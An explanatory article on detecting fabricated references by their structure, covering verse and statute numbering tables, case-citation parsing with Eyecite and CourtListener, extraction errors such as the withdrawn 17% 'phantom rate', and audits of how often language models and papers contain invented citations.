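# Checking references for fabrication by their structure: scripture, statutes, case reports, standards and patents

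## Canonical references and how models fabricate them

A canonical reference system is a shared scheme for pointing to a place in a text or an item in a series, without depending on any one copy. Readers with different printings of the Bible all find the same sentence at John 3:16, the sixteenth verse of the third chapter of John's Gospel. Statutes, case reports, standards and patents have similar schemes. 42 U.S.C. § 1983 is section 1983 of title 42 of the United States Code, the statute under which people sue state officials for violating their rights. 347 U.S. 483 gives the volume, series and first page of *Brown v. Board of Education* in the printed reports of the US Supreme Court. A lawyer may add a pinpoint citation, which gives the exact page or paragraph within the case. ISO 9001:2015, clause 7.5 covers documented information in an international standard for quality management, and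 US 6,285,999 is the patent on PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write references in all these forms, some of them false. A fabricated reference points to a source that does not exist or contains invented details, while a misattributed reference points to a real source but attaches a name, quotation or claim that does not belong to it. Some false references break the rules of their numbering system, and a program can detect those without understanding the text. For example, a reference to John 3:40 is wrong because John 3 has only 36 verses.

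### Why a model produces references with nothing behind them

A reference combines a regular form, such as volume, abbreviation, page and year, with arbitrary numbers. The form recurs in millions of documents, and a model trained to continue text learns it much as it learns spelling. A model has to retain each number from its training text, because nothing in the name *Brown v. Board of Education* implies page 483. When it hasn't retained the number, its training still favours a continuation that looks like a citation, so it produces a plausible number instead. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) calls the results "citation-shaped entries".

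Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this contrast between regular and arbitrary facts into mathematics. They divide all plausible strings into a valid set V and an error set E, and turn the model into a classifier that labels a string valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Write err for the share of the model's output that is false. Write err_iiv for the share of strings the classifier labels wrongly, on a test made half of valid strings and half of random errors. Then

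err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration and is small after the first stage of training. Spelling has a pattern, so the classifier does well on it and the bound permits a low error rate. Birthdays have none, and each person has 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, so the classifier fails and the model must err. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from that first stage to get at least a fifth of them wrong. A case name and its page number are related much as a person and a birthday are, with more wrong answers to choose from. Obscure cases should therefore suffer more than famous ones. Later training could in principle teach abstention, a model's choice to give no reference or to say it is unsure, although most benchmarks reward a guess over a blank.

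Models can follow formal rules for citations and still fabricate them. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) put 144 research questions to four models without search access, under five sets of instructions, and looked up the 17,443 resulting citations in two scholarly databases. The databases confirmed 47.5% of the citations from the best combination of model and instructions. When the models were told to cite only papers from a given span of years, at most 2.6% of any model's citations fell outside it, yet the confirmed share for Claude Sonnet dropped from 38.1% to 11.9%. A program that tested only format and date would have passed nearly all of these citations. Unconfirmed citations are not always fabricated, however. The researchers checked 35 of the doubtful ones by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, while 15 remained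 unclear.

Those models, including GPT-4o, are now old, but fabrication rates still vary widely among somewhat newer ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports rates across ten models ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5.

Structural tests examine numbers, so their usefulness depends on which part of a reference is wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) surveys earlier studies, which found that when a model cites a real paper, the title is the most accurate field and the DOI (the identifier publishers assign to an article) the least, with frequent errors in volume and page numbers. That is encouraging for structural testing, but the pattern is not universal. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) asked models for computer science references from memory in eight citation styles and found that author names,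 to which no numbering rule applies, were the least accurate field.

### Five tests, from cheap to expensive

A checker can ask five questions about a reference, each of which takes more work to answer than the one before. The table applies them to the citation of *Brown*, which occupies pages 483 to 496 of its volume.

| Test | What the checker needs | A citation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well formed? | A pattern for the format | U.S. 347, 483 |
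| Is it in range? | A list of volumes and their last pages | 347 U.S. 4830 |
| Does it exist? | A database of opinions | 347 U.S. 490, a page in the middle of *Brown* |
| Do the name and words match? | The title and text of the opinion | *Smith v. Jones*, 347 U.S. 483 |
| Does it support the claim? | The opinion and a competent reader | 347 U.S. 483, cited as approving segregated schools |

A structural check uses only the rules of the numbering system. The format and range tests are structural checks, and some systems allow two others. The first checks whether the number is consistent with the date. Volume 347 of the U.S. Reports contains decisions from 1954, so the volume and year in "347 U.S. 483 (1987)" don't match. The second uses a check digit, such as the one in a book's ISBN, which is computed from the rest of the number so that most mistyped numbers fail the check.

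An existence lookup checks in a database whether the exact reference belongs to a real item, so the database needs good coverage. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that CourtListener, a free collection of US court records, matches citations against more than 18 million. A content match compares the names, words or claim attached to a reference with what the source contains, which covers the last two rows of the table. The effort this takes varies widely. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) sorts the errors in real court filings by what it takes to find them. A database lookup is enough to find a non-existent case or a case name that does not fit its citation, but the checker needs the opinion itself to find a wrong pinpoint page, a misquotation or a misrepresented holding.

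People also make mistakes in citations that still have the correct form. Liu and colleagues tested an AI citation checker on appellate briefs from before the spread of language models and found a brief that cited "216 F.3d 659" when the correct volume of the Federal Reporter was 276. The mistyped volume also exists. A flag from any of these tests is therefore evidence of an error, but little evidence of who or what made it.

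### Density

Density is the share of well-formed, in-range references in a system that identify something real. The US patent office numbers its patents consecutively, so almost every number up to the latest one belongs to a patent, and density is close to 1. Bible verses are nearly as dense. Case reports are much less dense if a reference must give the first page of an opinion. *Brown* fills fourteen pages, but only one of those page numbers identifies it under that rule. In a volume whose opinions average ten pages, density is roughly 0.1.

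If a model picks an in-range number at random in a system with density *d*, the number is unassigned with probability 1 − *d*. An existence lookup can expose only unassigned numbers, so it catches nine invented numbers in ten at a density of 0.1 and one in a hundred at 0.99. An invented patent number for a drug, for example, might belong to a genuine patent on a door hinge. The lookup would return a record, and a checker would have to compare the titles to notice the misattribution.

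How well the range test works depends on how often invented numbers exceed the real range. John 3 has 36 verses, so if a model picked a verse at random between 1 and 99, the test would catch 63 of the 99 possibilities. If it picked between 1 and 40, the test would catch 4 of 40. Models do not pick at random, and one that has learned the usual length of a chapter will seldom produce verse 99, so these calculations give a starting estimate that only measurement can correct.

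### Cheap checks as oversight

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI output that stay affordable and reliable as the output grows in volume or difficulty. Having a person read every cited case does not scale. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and collected more than 8,000 citations. The newer models cited more cases per document and drew on a broader, less familiar set, which can take longer to verify.

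A structural check takes almost no computation per reference and gives the same answer every time. It also doesn't rely on a second language model, which might share the first one's errors. The check is no harder to run on difficult subject matter, since John 3 has 36 verses whether it is cited in a school essay or a doctoral thesis. These properties make it a candidate for scalable oversight, but its reliability is in doubt because it tests only whether the cited location is valid, without examining the text there.

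Three quantities describe how well a checker does. The catch rate is the share of fabricated references that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct references that it flags. The base rate is the share of references that are fabricated before anyone runs a check. With *c* for the catch rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the share of flags that are right is

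*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If a check catches 30% of fabrications and wrongly flags 1% of correct references, about 77% of its flags will be right on raw model output where 10% of references are fabricated. On a body of papers where 0.4% of references are fabricated, only about 11% of its flags will be right, and reviewers will spend most of their time on sound references.

Existing reference checkers can raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five database-matching checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. RefChecker flagged 32 of the 33 problematic references (97%), but also 36 of the 71 sound ones (51%). HalluCiteChecker flagged fewer of the sound references (28%), but caught only 55% of the problematic ones. The sample comes from only three documents, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

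### How common fabricated references are

The best-known count comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, who keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It held 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), up from 690 in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Most involve people representing themselves, Hicks notes, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as did *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous.

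Robert also reports a decline during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not think "there are that many cases, all things considered". The decline may shrink, however, as more cases from recent quarters are found. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 earlier cases, well above the 690 on record in mid-December, so Charlotin probably found many of those late. Liu and colleagues also found no steady improvement in free ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 fabricated or misstated 6.57% of its legal citations, a higher rate than some earlier versions.

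Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It omits false citations that no judge noticed, and some entries concern false quotations or misdescribed cases.

Two large audits of scientific references appeared in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published one as a letter in *The Lancet*. They took 2.5 million biomedical papers, dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They compared each citation with the record at its attached DOI or PubMed number. If the two disagreed, they searched scholarly databases for the cited title and counted the reference as fabricated if the title appeared in none of them. Among 97.1 million references they found 4,046 fabrications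 in 2,810 papers, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references…*, an announcement from the University of Eastern Finland, the home institution of one of the researchers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

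Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked references by title instead. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections and searched for each title in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and finally Google Scholar. Some real references fail this search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models came into wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN (a repository of working papers in the social sciences and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Projecting to the end of the year, they estimated a total of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

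Human screening removed few non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When they traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the false references remained.

The two audits report very different rates of fabrication for the archive they share. Topaz and colleagues found about one fabricated reference in 24,000, and Zhao and colleagues about one in 370. Timing explains part of the gap, since the lower rate is an average over three years and the higher one comes from a single late month. Selection probably explains more. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifier, which invented papers are less likely to have. They also estimated how many of their flags were right (precision) but not how many fabrications they missed (recall), according to Practical Neurology. Their figure is best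 read as a lower bound. The estimate from Zhao and colleagues is closer to a true base rate, but a base rate can't show whether a particular reference is false.

Neither audit proves that a language model wrote each false reference, as Badalova and Mayr stress. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills (businesses that sell fake research articles) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. The evidence from Zhao and colleagues is correlational. Untraceable references became more common as language models spread, and their rate is higher in fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (r = 0.441 across arXiv subfields).

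## Extracting references from text and putting them in standard form

Before a checker can test a reference, it has to find it in the text, split it into fields such as volume and page, and rewrite those fields in a standard form. Authors write the same reference in several ways, and a table or database may hold only one of them. Errors at this stage are easy to mistake for fabrication. For example, if extraction from a PDF adds a digit to a page number, that number can fail a range test just as an invented one does.

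### Finding a citation and splitting it into fields

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), as an example of a full citation. A full citation includes the case name, court and year as well as the volume, reporter and page numbers. A program can search for the volume, reporter and page as a number followed by an abbreviation and another number. But "12 May 2024" fits the same pattern, so the program also needs a list of reporter abbreviations.

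Eyecite is an open-source parser built around such a list. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, developed it with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab. The list, Free Law Project's *Reporters Database*, covers nearly 1,000 reporters from 1754 to the present. It gives each reporter's start and end dates, its official abbreviation and the variants the developers found while parsing more than fifty million citations. The developers consider the list complete except for "niche, small, regional reporters".

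Lawyers shorten a citation after its first use. *Bush v. Gore*, 531 U.S. 98, becomes "531 U.S., at 99", "*Bush*, supra, at 100" or "Id., at 101". Eyecite recognises all three forms, along with statutes and law journals, according to Free Law Project's *Open Source Tools*. A cruder parser that ignored the word "at" would mistake the second page of the opinion for the start of another case, 531 U.S. 99, and report a case that doesn't exist. "Id." is harder to parse because the program has to carry the volume and reporter forward from the previous citation. If it misses that citation, it will attach page 101 to the wrong case.

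Statutes raise a similar problem. *Bundesrecht* (2026) presents an open parser for German federal law that handles strings such as "§ 312 i.V.m. § 355 BGB", meaning section 312 read together with section 355 of the Civil Code. The string contains two references, but the code appears only at the end, so the parser has to add it to the first.

A parsing error can also hide a bad reference. The reference "1 John 3:30" is impossible because 1 John 3 has only 24 verses. If the parser drops the leading "1", the reference becomes John 3:30, a real verse in a different book, and passes the check.

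### Mapping variants to one form

CourtListener's lookup service carries out all these steps on case citations. Its documentation, Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, uses *Obergefell v. Hodges* as an example. (An API lets other programs send queries to a service.) If a brief cites the case as "576 US 644", Eyecite splits the string into volume 576, reporter "US" and page 644, finds "US" among the known variants of "U.S.", and produces "576 U.S. 644". The service then searches for that form. It returns both the original and corrected citations, with the original's position in the text so a reviewer can go straight to the passage.

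Some abbreviations have more than one expansion. "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, and the service returns all three as normalised forms. Two of them match real cases, *Louis v. Steamboat Buckeye* at 1 Handy 150 and *Fell v. Parke* at 1 Haw. 150. A checker should keep every reading until another field rules some out. Here the case name would identify the right reporter, and the year might too, since the Reporters Database records when each series ran. Ambiguity also makes fabrications harder to catch, because an invented page number after "1 H." could match a real case in any of the three series.

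Case names also need to be put in standard form before they are compared. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a test of a commercial checker that relies on CourtListener and requires names to be 80% similar. Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist, gave it one of his own appellate briefs with a few invented citations added. The checker caught the invented citations but also rejected the genuine *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*, because CourtListener spells out "United States Department of Justice" and the two names were only 71.7% similar. Ambrogi didn't mind checking a few false alarms in his own brief, but they would be a problem for someone screening thousands. Expanding standard abbreviations in both names before comparing them would prevent this kind of error.

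### The lookup service and its status codes

The service accepts a single citation or a block of text and returns one of five codes for each citation. It searches 18,119,492 citations, up from nearly ten million at launch. Lissner presented it at the time, in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, as a guardrail for people who generate legal text with AI.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
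|---|---|---|
| 200 | Found | 576 U.S. 644 |
| 300 | Matches more than one case | 1 H. 150 |
| 400 | Looks like a citation, but the reporter is not in the list | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 404 | Well formed, but not found | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 429 | Not looked up, because the request held too many citations | The 251st citation in a request |

Codes 400 and 404 rest on different evidence. Code 400 is a structural failure that depends only on the list of reporters, so gaps in the collection of opinions cannot cause it. A real citation can still get this code if the reporter is obscure or written in an unlisted form, or if the string is garbled. Code 404 means that the reporter exists but the search found nothing at that volume and page. The page may be invented or fall in the middle of an opinion, or the case may be real but missing from CourtListener. The code also covers out-of-range numbers, such as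 347 U.S. 4830, so a checker must run its own range test first to separate impossible citations from those that were merely not found.

Liu and colleagues made the non-existent citations in their benchmark by attaching random numbers to reporters that do not exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". A list of reporters is enough to expose these, but it would not expose an invented page in a genuine reporter. Results on these citations are therefore weak evidence of how well a checker detects that harder kind of fabrication.

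The service does not look up statutes, law journals, "id." or "supra" citations, or citations with a blank where the volume or page should be. Free Law Project directs users who need to match the first four to Eyecite itself. The service returns an empty list when it finds no citations in a text, so an empty list does not show that the text is free of fabricated references. It also does not extract pinpoint pages, so Liu and colleagues had to write their own pattern for them.

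A request can hold up to 64,000 characters, about 50 pages, and the service looks up at most 250 citations from it. The service also limits users to 60 valid citations a minute, so the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected, with more than 1,000 citations, would take around 17 minutes. By default, Free Law Project also limits users to 125 requests a day, or 31,250 citations if every request is full. A program that treats code 429 ("too many requests") as "not found" will report unchecked citations as fabricated once it passes a limit.

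### How extraction errors produced a 17% "phantom rate"

In January 2026 İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17.0% of the references in recent surveys of AI research were "phantoms" that led to no existing work. The study took 50 survey papers from arXiv and extracted 5,514 citations from their PDFs. A program tried any DOI or arXiv number it found, then searched for the title and scored the best match as

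100 × (1 − *d*/*m*)

where *d* is the number of single-character edits that turn one string into the other and *m* is the length of the longer string. A score of 85 or more counted as valid, 50 to 85 as "sloppy" and anything lower as a phantom. There were 939 phantoms, and another 32.3% of citations remained "unknown". İlter called 17% a lower bound and described an "equilibrium of decay", in which half of all citations would become unverifiable within about four generations of surveys. Yet the paper itself put 78.5% of the phantoms down to garbled text, and still counted them in the headline figure.

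A reader's question prompted İlter to repeat the audit. The second version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (November 2026), takes the references from the authors' uploaded source files, which avoids PDF extraction. İlter judged 13 of the 9,012 references (0.14%) to be fabricated or probably fabricated.

None of the 939 phantoms was among them. The program verified 652 of the phantoms as real works. Another 42 were either real works with faulty details, non-academic sources, or references the program could not check. İlter reviewed another 37 by hand and found no fabrications. The remaining 208 matched no reference in the source files and were probably scraps of tables, captions and broken lines.

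One search pattern caused much of the trouble. It allowed letters, dots, colons and slashes to continue a DOI, so when the PDF extraction lost the space after a DOI, the pattern included the words that followed. The genuine DOI 10.1145/3544548.3581340 was extracted with "URL" and a web address attached, failed to resolve, and was recorded as a hallucinated identifier. Of the 154 phantoms with supposedly broken links, 116 had extra text attached and 33 were cut short, such as "10.48550/ar". Missing spaces also disrupted title matching. To prevent this, the first version set aside any string with fewer than one space per ten characters, but some damaged titles still got through.

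The first version of the program also missed all 13 real fabrications because it failed to extract them. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which contain 3,079 references (a third of the total) and nine of the fabrications. It extracted some citations from the other papers, but none from the four remaining fabrications.

İlter withdrew the 17% rate, the breakdown of its causes, the projected decay and the claim of a lower bound. İlter also withdrew the flat trend, because the papers spanned about four and a half months, not the sixteen reported in the first version. İlter kept one recommendation, that submission systems should check references automatically, but added the condition that they report their evidence and uncertainty instead of only a pass or fail.

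The new figure has its own weaknesses. İlter had no second reviewer, and 280 of the 326 manual verdicts rest on the automatically retrieved record and bibliographic knowledge, without an individual search. The count also includes only references that İlter could show to be fabricated, so the true rate may be somewhat higher than 0.14%. These weaknesses don't make the original figure credible, because most of the phantoms turned out to be works that anyone can look up.

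### Ruling out extraction errors

A checker should compare the extracted string with the original page before calling a reference fabricated, and should read source files instead of the PDF where they exist. It should also record "not found" and "not checked" separately, as İlter advises, so that a failed query is not mistaken for evidence of fabrication. Even a correctly extracted identifier can fail to resolve when the reference is real. For example, the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, displays numbers beginning 10.5555 as DOIs without registering them.

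*Source or It Didn't Happen* tested the same checkers on PDFs and on BibTeX files, which store references already split into fields. A tool called Hallucinator wrongly flagged 3% of sound references from BibTeX and 17% from PDFs. In the study's field-by-field test of parsing, a rule-based parser got the volume right 93.5% of the time and the authors 85.6%. Parsing the text again with a language model raised these to 99.8% and 98.2%, but identifiers reached only 96.5%, even when the model was also given an image of the page. If 3.5% of identifiers are misread and 0.4% of references are fabricated, misread identifiers outnumber fabrications by almost nine to one.

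A language model used as a parser may also make up a field. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by requiring every extracted field to appear word for word in the original text, which a program can confirm with a string search.

Cleaner extraction reduces false flags but does not replace a human check. When Zhao and colleagues first searched for the titles in their audit, 4.9% had no match. Removing non-academic sources cut this to 2.33%, and re-extracting the remaining titles cut it to 1.54%, all before they consulted Google Scholar. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, manually checked 464 suspect references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. One of the 30 had a real title with the wrong authors. The page number helped to expose it, because no paper in the cited proceedings starts on page 974.

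An easy way to test an extractor is to run it on text written before language models came into wide use, because almost any flag it raises there is a false alarm or a human mistake.

1. Collect documents of the kind and file format that the checker will face, dated before late 2022. Liu and colleagues used federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021.
2. Mark every reference in a small sample by hand. Count how many the extractor finds and how many fields it gets exactly right, and look into any document that yields none.
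3. Run the whole checker on the full set and sort the flags by cause: bad extraction, an unlisted variant, a gap in the database or a genuine typing error. In Liu and colleagues' briefs, the lookup failed to find 2,854 of 27,949 citations, about 10%. Most were numbers from the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis, which a checker can recognise by their form and report as "not checked".
4. Fix the patterns and lists, then repeat the test on documents that played no part in the fixing.
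5. Use the remaining flag rate as the baseline for new text, as Zhao and colleagues did in their audit, and treat only the excess as a sign of fabrication.

Testing on old text doesn't show whether a checker recognizes newer citation forms. The fourth series of the Federal Reporter, "F.4th", began in 2021, so a list of reporters compiled before then could work perfectly on older briefs but reject every recent federal appeals case as structurally invalid.

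## Checking verses, statute sections and standards clauses against a numbering table

Scripture, statutes and standards have nested, numbered parts, such as the books, chapters and verses of the Bible. A numbering table lists every valid division in one edition of a text. Once a parser has split a reference into fields, a program can look them up in the table and flag any combination that isn't there.

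### Testing a verse

The program works down the tree and reports the level at which a reference fails. In the King James Bible, Romans 8:28 passes because there is a book called Romans, it has a chapter 8, and that chapter has a verse 28. Romans 8:40 fails at the verse because the chapter ends at verse 39. Romans 17:3 fails at the chapter because the book has only 16 chapters. Hezekiah 6:1 fails at the book because no book is named after Hezekiah, a king of Judah. For a range such as Romans 8:38–9:2, the program checks that both ends exist and are in the right order.

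The tables for the Bible and the Qur'an, whose chapters are called surahs, are small enough to store in full.

| | Protestant Bible (King James numbering) | Qur'an (common count) |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 66 | – |
| Chapters or surahs | 1,189 | 114 |
| Verses | 31,102 | 6,236 |
| Average length | 26 verses | 55 verses |
| Shortest | Psalm 117, 2 verses | Surahs 103, 108 and 110, 3 verses each |
| Longest | Psalm 119, 176 verses | Surah 2, 286 verses |

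The program must handle some conventions before the lookup. "Jude 5" means verse 5 of Jude's only chapter. In "Genesis 2:4a" the letter marks the first half of verse 4, so the program should drop it. An incomplete reference may leave nothing to test. For *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026), Akbar, Hussain and colleagues put questions about Islam to six AI systems and found that incomplete references to hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of Muhammad, were one of the recurring faults.

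The same arithmetic as for John 3 applies to an average Bible chapter, which has about 26 verses. If a model picks a verse evenly from 1 to 30, it lands on a real one 26 times in 30, so 87% of its inventions pass. More generally, a number picked evenly from 1 to *m* in a chapter of *n* verses passes with probability

min(*n*, *m*) / *m*

The same guesses would pass less than 87% of the time over the whole Bible, because short chapters lower the average and very long ones can't offset them. Only 2 of 30 guesses would pass for Psalm 117. All 30 would pass for Psalm 119, but they would also pass for any chapter with exactly 30 verses.

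Near misses are harder to catch. If a model gives the right chapter but the verse after the correct one, the reference fails only when the correct verse is the last in its chapter. The King James Bible has 31,102 verses, of which 1,189 end a chapter, so if writers cited all verses equally often, about 96% of these errors would pass. In the Qur'an, about 98% would. Checking against the table also can't reveal that a writer has misquoted a real verse or attached it to the wrong claim.

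### Verse numbers that differ between editions

A correct reference can fail if the checker uses the wrong table. The book of Joel has four chapters in Hebrew and three in the King James, because the Hebrew text treats Joel 2:28–32 as a separate chapter. Joel 4:3 in a Jewish Bible is therefore Joel 3:3 in the King James, and a checker using a King James table will reject Joel 4:3. The New American Bible, which Catholics in the United States hear at Mass, also has four chapters. Malachi has three chapters in Hebrew and four in the King James, so a checker using a Hebrew table will reject Malachi 4:5, a correct King James reference.

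In the Psalms, a mismatch often goes unnoticed because the number exists in both systems. Greek and Latin Bibles join Psalms 9 and 10 into one, so most later psalms are numbered one lower than in the King James. "The Lord is my shepherd" opens Psalm 23 in the King James and Psalm 22 in the Vulgate, the traditional Latin Bible. A reference to Psalm 22:4 passes a check against either table, but the verse is about the valley of the shadow of death in the Vulgate and about ancestors who trusted in God in the King James. Jewish editions also tend to number a psalm's title as part of the text, so Psalm 51 has 21 verses in Hebrew and 19 in the King James.

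Some modern translations leave out verses that the oldest manuscripts lack. In the New International Version, for example, Acts 8 goes from verse 36 to verse 38. Acts 8:37 would pass a check against a table that stores only the last verse of each chapter, because the chapter runs to verse 40, so rejecting it requires a table that lists every verse separately. But a scholar might cite Acts 8:37 to discuss its omission, so "absent from this edition" is a better message than "invalid".

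Verse counts in the Qur'an also vary. The total of 6,236 follows the tradition of the city of Kufa, as do most printed copies. Surah 2 has 286 verses in that count and 285 in the Medinan count, which many North African copies follow.

Every table should be labelled with its edition, and the checker needs a rule for choosing between tables. If a document names its translation, the program can use that table. If not, it can check all the document's references against several tables and pick the one with the fewest failures, since most writers keep to a single Bible. When a reference fails there but passes in another table, the program can report which edition it fits. Accepting any reference that is valid in some edition would be simpler, but it would let more fabricated references through. An invented verse in Joel 4, or in Daniel 13, which only Catholic and Orthodox Bibles include, would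 pass even in an essay based on the King James.

### Sections of the United States Code

The United States Code arranges the general and permanent federal laws into 54 titles by subject. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel of the House of Representatives edits the Code and explains the numbering in its *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features*.

Many designations contain letters and hyphens, so a checker can't simply compare a section with the last number in its title. 42 U.S.C. § 653a is a separate section, whereas the "a" in Genesis 2:4a only marks part of a verse. The hyphen in 2 U.S.C. § 60j-1 is part of the section's name, but in "42 U.S.C. §§ 601-619" it marks a range. The table should store each designation as text, and the program should look up the whole string before trying to split it.

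The numbering also has large gaps. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions and Glossary* gives § 10101 as the first section of title 51, which covers space programmes. The drafters built the chapter number, 101, into the section number, so no section has a lower number. A test that checked only whether a number was above the last section of title 51 would accept § 5000, but a check against the full list would reject it. Title 53 has no sections. These gaps lower the density of the numbering, so the table catches more randomly invented citations here than in a chapter of the Bible.

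A list of sections is not enough to check some valid citations. The United States Code prints some laws as notes under a section, with the same legal force as the section itself. One whole act, Public Law 108-347, appears this way under 22 U.S.C. § 5811. Titles 5, 11, 18 and 28 have appendices, some of which keep the section numbers of the original acts.

An act's original section numbers also cause errors because they rarely match the Code's. For example, section 401 of the Social Security Act is 42 U.S.C. § 601. If a parser wrongly converts it to 42 U.S.C. § 401, the citation passes the check because that section exists, though it covers the trust funds that pay old-age and disability benefits. A checker can translate between the two systems using Table III, a conversion list published by the Office.

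### Validity on a given date

Section numbers change over time. For example, Congress has moved the provision on the Defense Department's general counsel twice, according to the source credit printed beneath it.

| Citation | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 137 | September 1962 | October 1986 |
| 10 U.S.C. § 139 | October 1986 | November 1993 |
| 10 U.S.C. § 140 | November 1993 | Present |

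A 1990 brief that cites § 139 for the general counsel is correct. The same citation in a 2026 brief is wrong because § 139 now covers the department's director of operational testing, but it still passes a check that only confirms the section exists. The Code's editors add "Prior Provisions" notes to show which earlier sections had the same number.

To handle such changes, each row of the table needs a designation, the provision it refers to, a start date and an end date. A citation to section *s* on date *D* passes if some row for *s* has

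start ≤ *D* < end

The row should also record why a section is no longer in the Code. Congress repeals some sections, and the editors omit others. According to the Office's FAQ, the Navajo-Hopi Land Settlement Act of 1974 once appeared at 25 U.S.C. § 640d. The editors later omitted it from the Code, but it is still the law, so marking it "repealed" would be wrong.

The Office of the Law Revision Counsel also sometimes reorganises crowded parts of the Code, moving provisions without changing their text. In 2017, for example, it moved the law under which the Justice Department sues police forces over patterns of misconduct from 42 U.S.C. § 14141 to 34 U.S.C. § 12601. Thousands of earlier documents correctly cite the old number. For titles that Congress has re-enacted in revised form, the Office's *Tables I, II, IV, V and VI of the United States Code* show where the old sections went. A section's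 absence from those tables indicates that Congress repealed it or that the editors omitted it.

A builder can compile the dates from official releases. The Office's *Prior Release Points* lists each update of the online Code, with its date and the titles it changed. A program can also request a section from a past edition because the web address includes the year.

A new release of the Code can omit a law that has already passed. Four updates between 29 December 2025 and 23 January 2026 left out Public Law 119-60, and the next one included it and changed 34 titles. A checker built from any of those four updates could have rejected a genuine new section. According to the Office's *Currency and Updating* page, each section online carries a list of pending updates, which a program can read before flagging a citation. A law in the Code may still not be in force. An act normally takes effect on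 the day it becomes law, but Congress can set another date.

Courts often apply the law in force when the disputed events took place, so the right date to test is not always the date of the document. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test of how well language models answer questions of Thai law, describes a case in which a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary. Her sister claimed her old-age payment under section 77 quater of the Social Security Act. Thailand's Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the section did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A citation to section 77 quater passes the numbering check on either date, although the answer to the sister's claim has changed.

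Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law as it stood on 1 September 2026 and found that half of them cited law that had since changed. Their figures for each court imply that about 15% of decisions cited at least one provision that is now repealed. A table listing only current law could wrongly flag a citation in any of these decisions as fabricated. A further 36% cited provisions that the legislature had amended but not repealed. The numbers of those provisions would normally still pass the check, however much the text had changed.

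The researchers also measured how the wrong text affects a model's answers. They gave 13 models the correct section numbers, with either the old text or the current one. Where an amendment had changed the legal rule, the models scored 0.45 points lower with the current text than with the old text, on a ten-point scale used by Thai bar examiners. The overlap between the sections they cited and those the court cited changed by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a check on section numbers would have shown almost no difference.

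### How often models invent statute sections

Several studies from 2026 measured how often models invent sections, and the rates vary widely between models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues asked 33 models about 500 Thai cases without giving them any legal text. They looked up each cited section in a collection of every dated version of 106,041 sections, and left out citations they couldn't settle this way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a much smaller model, invented 53.0% of the sections it cited.

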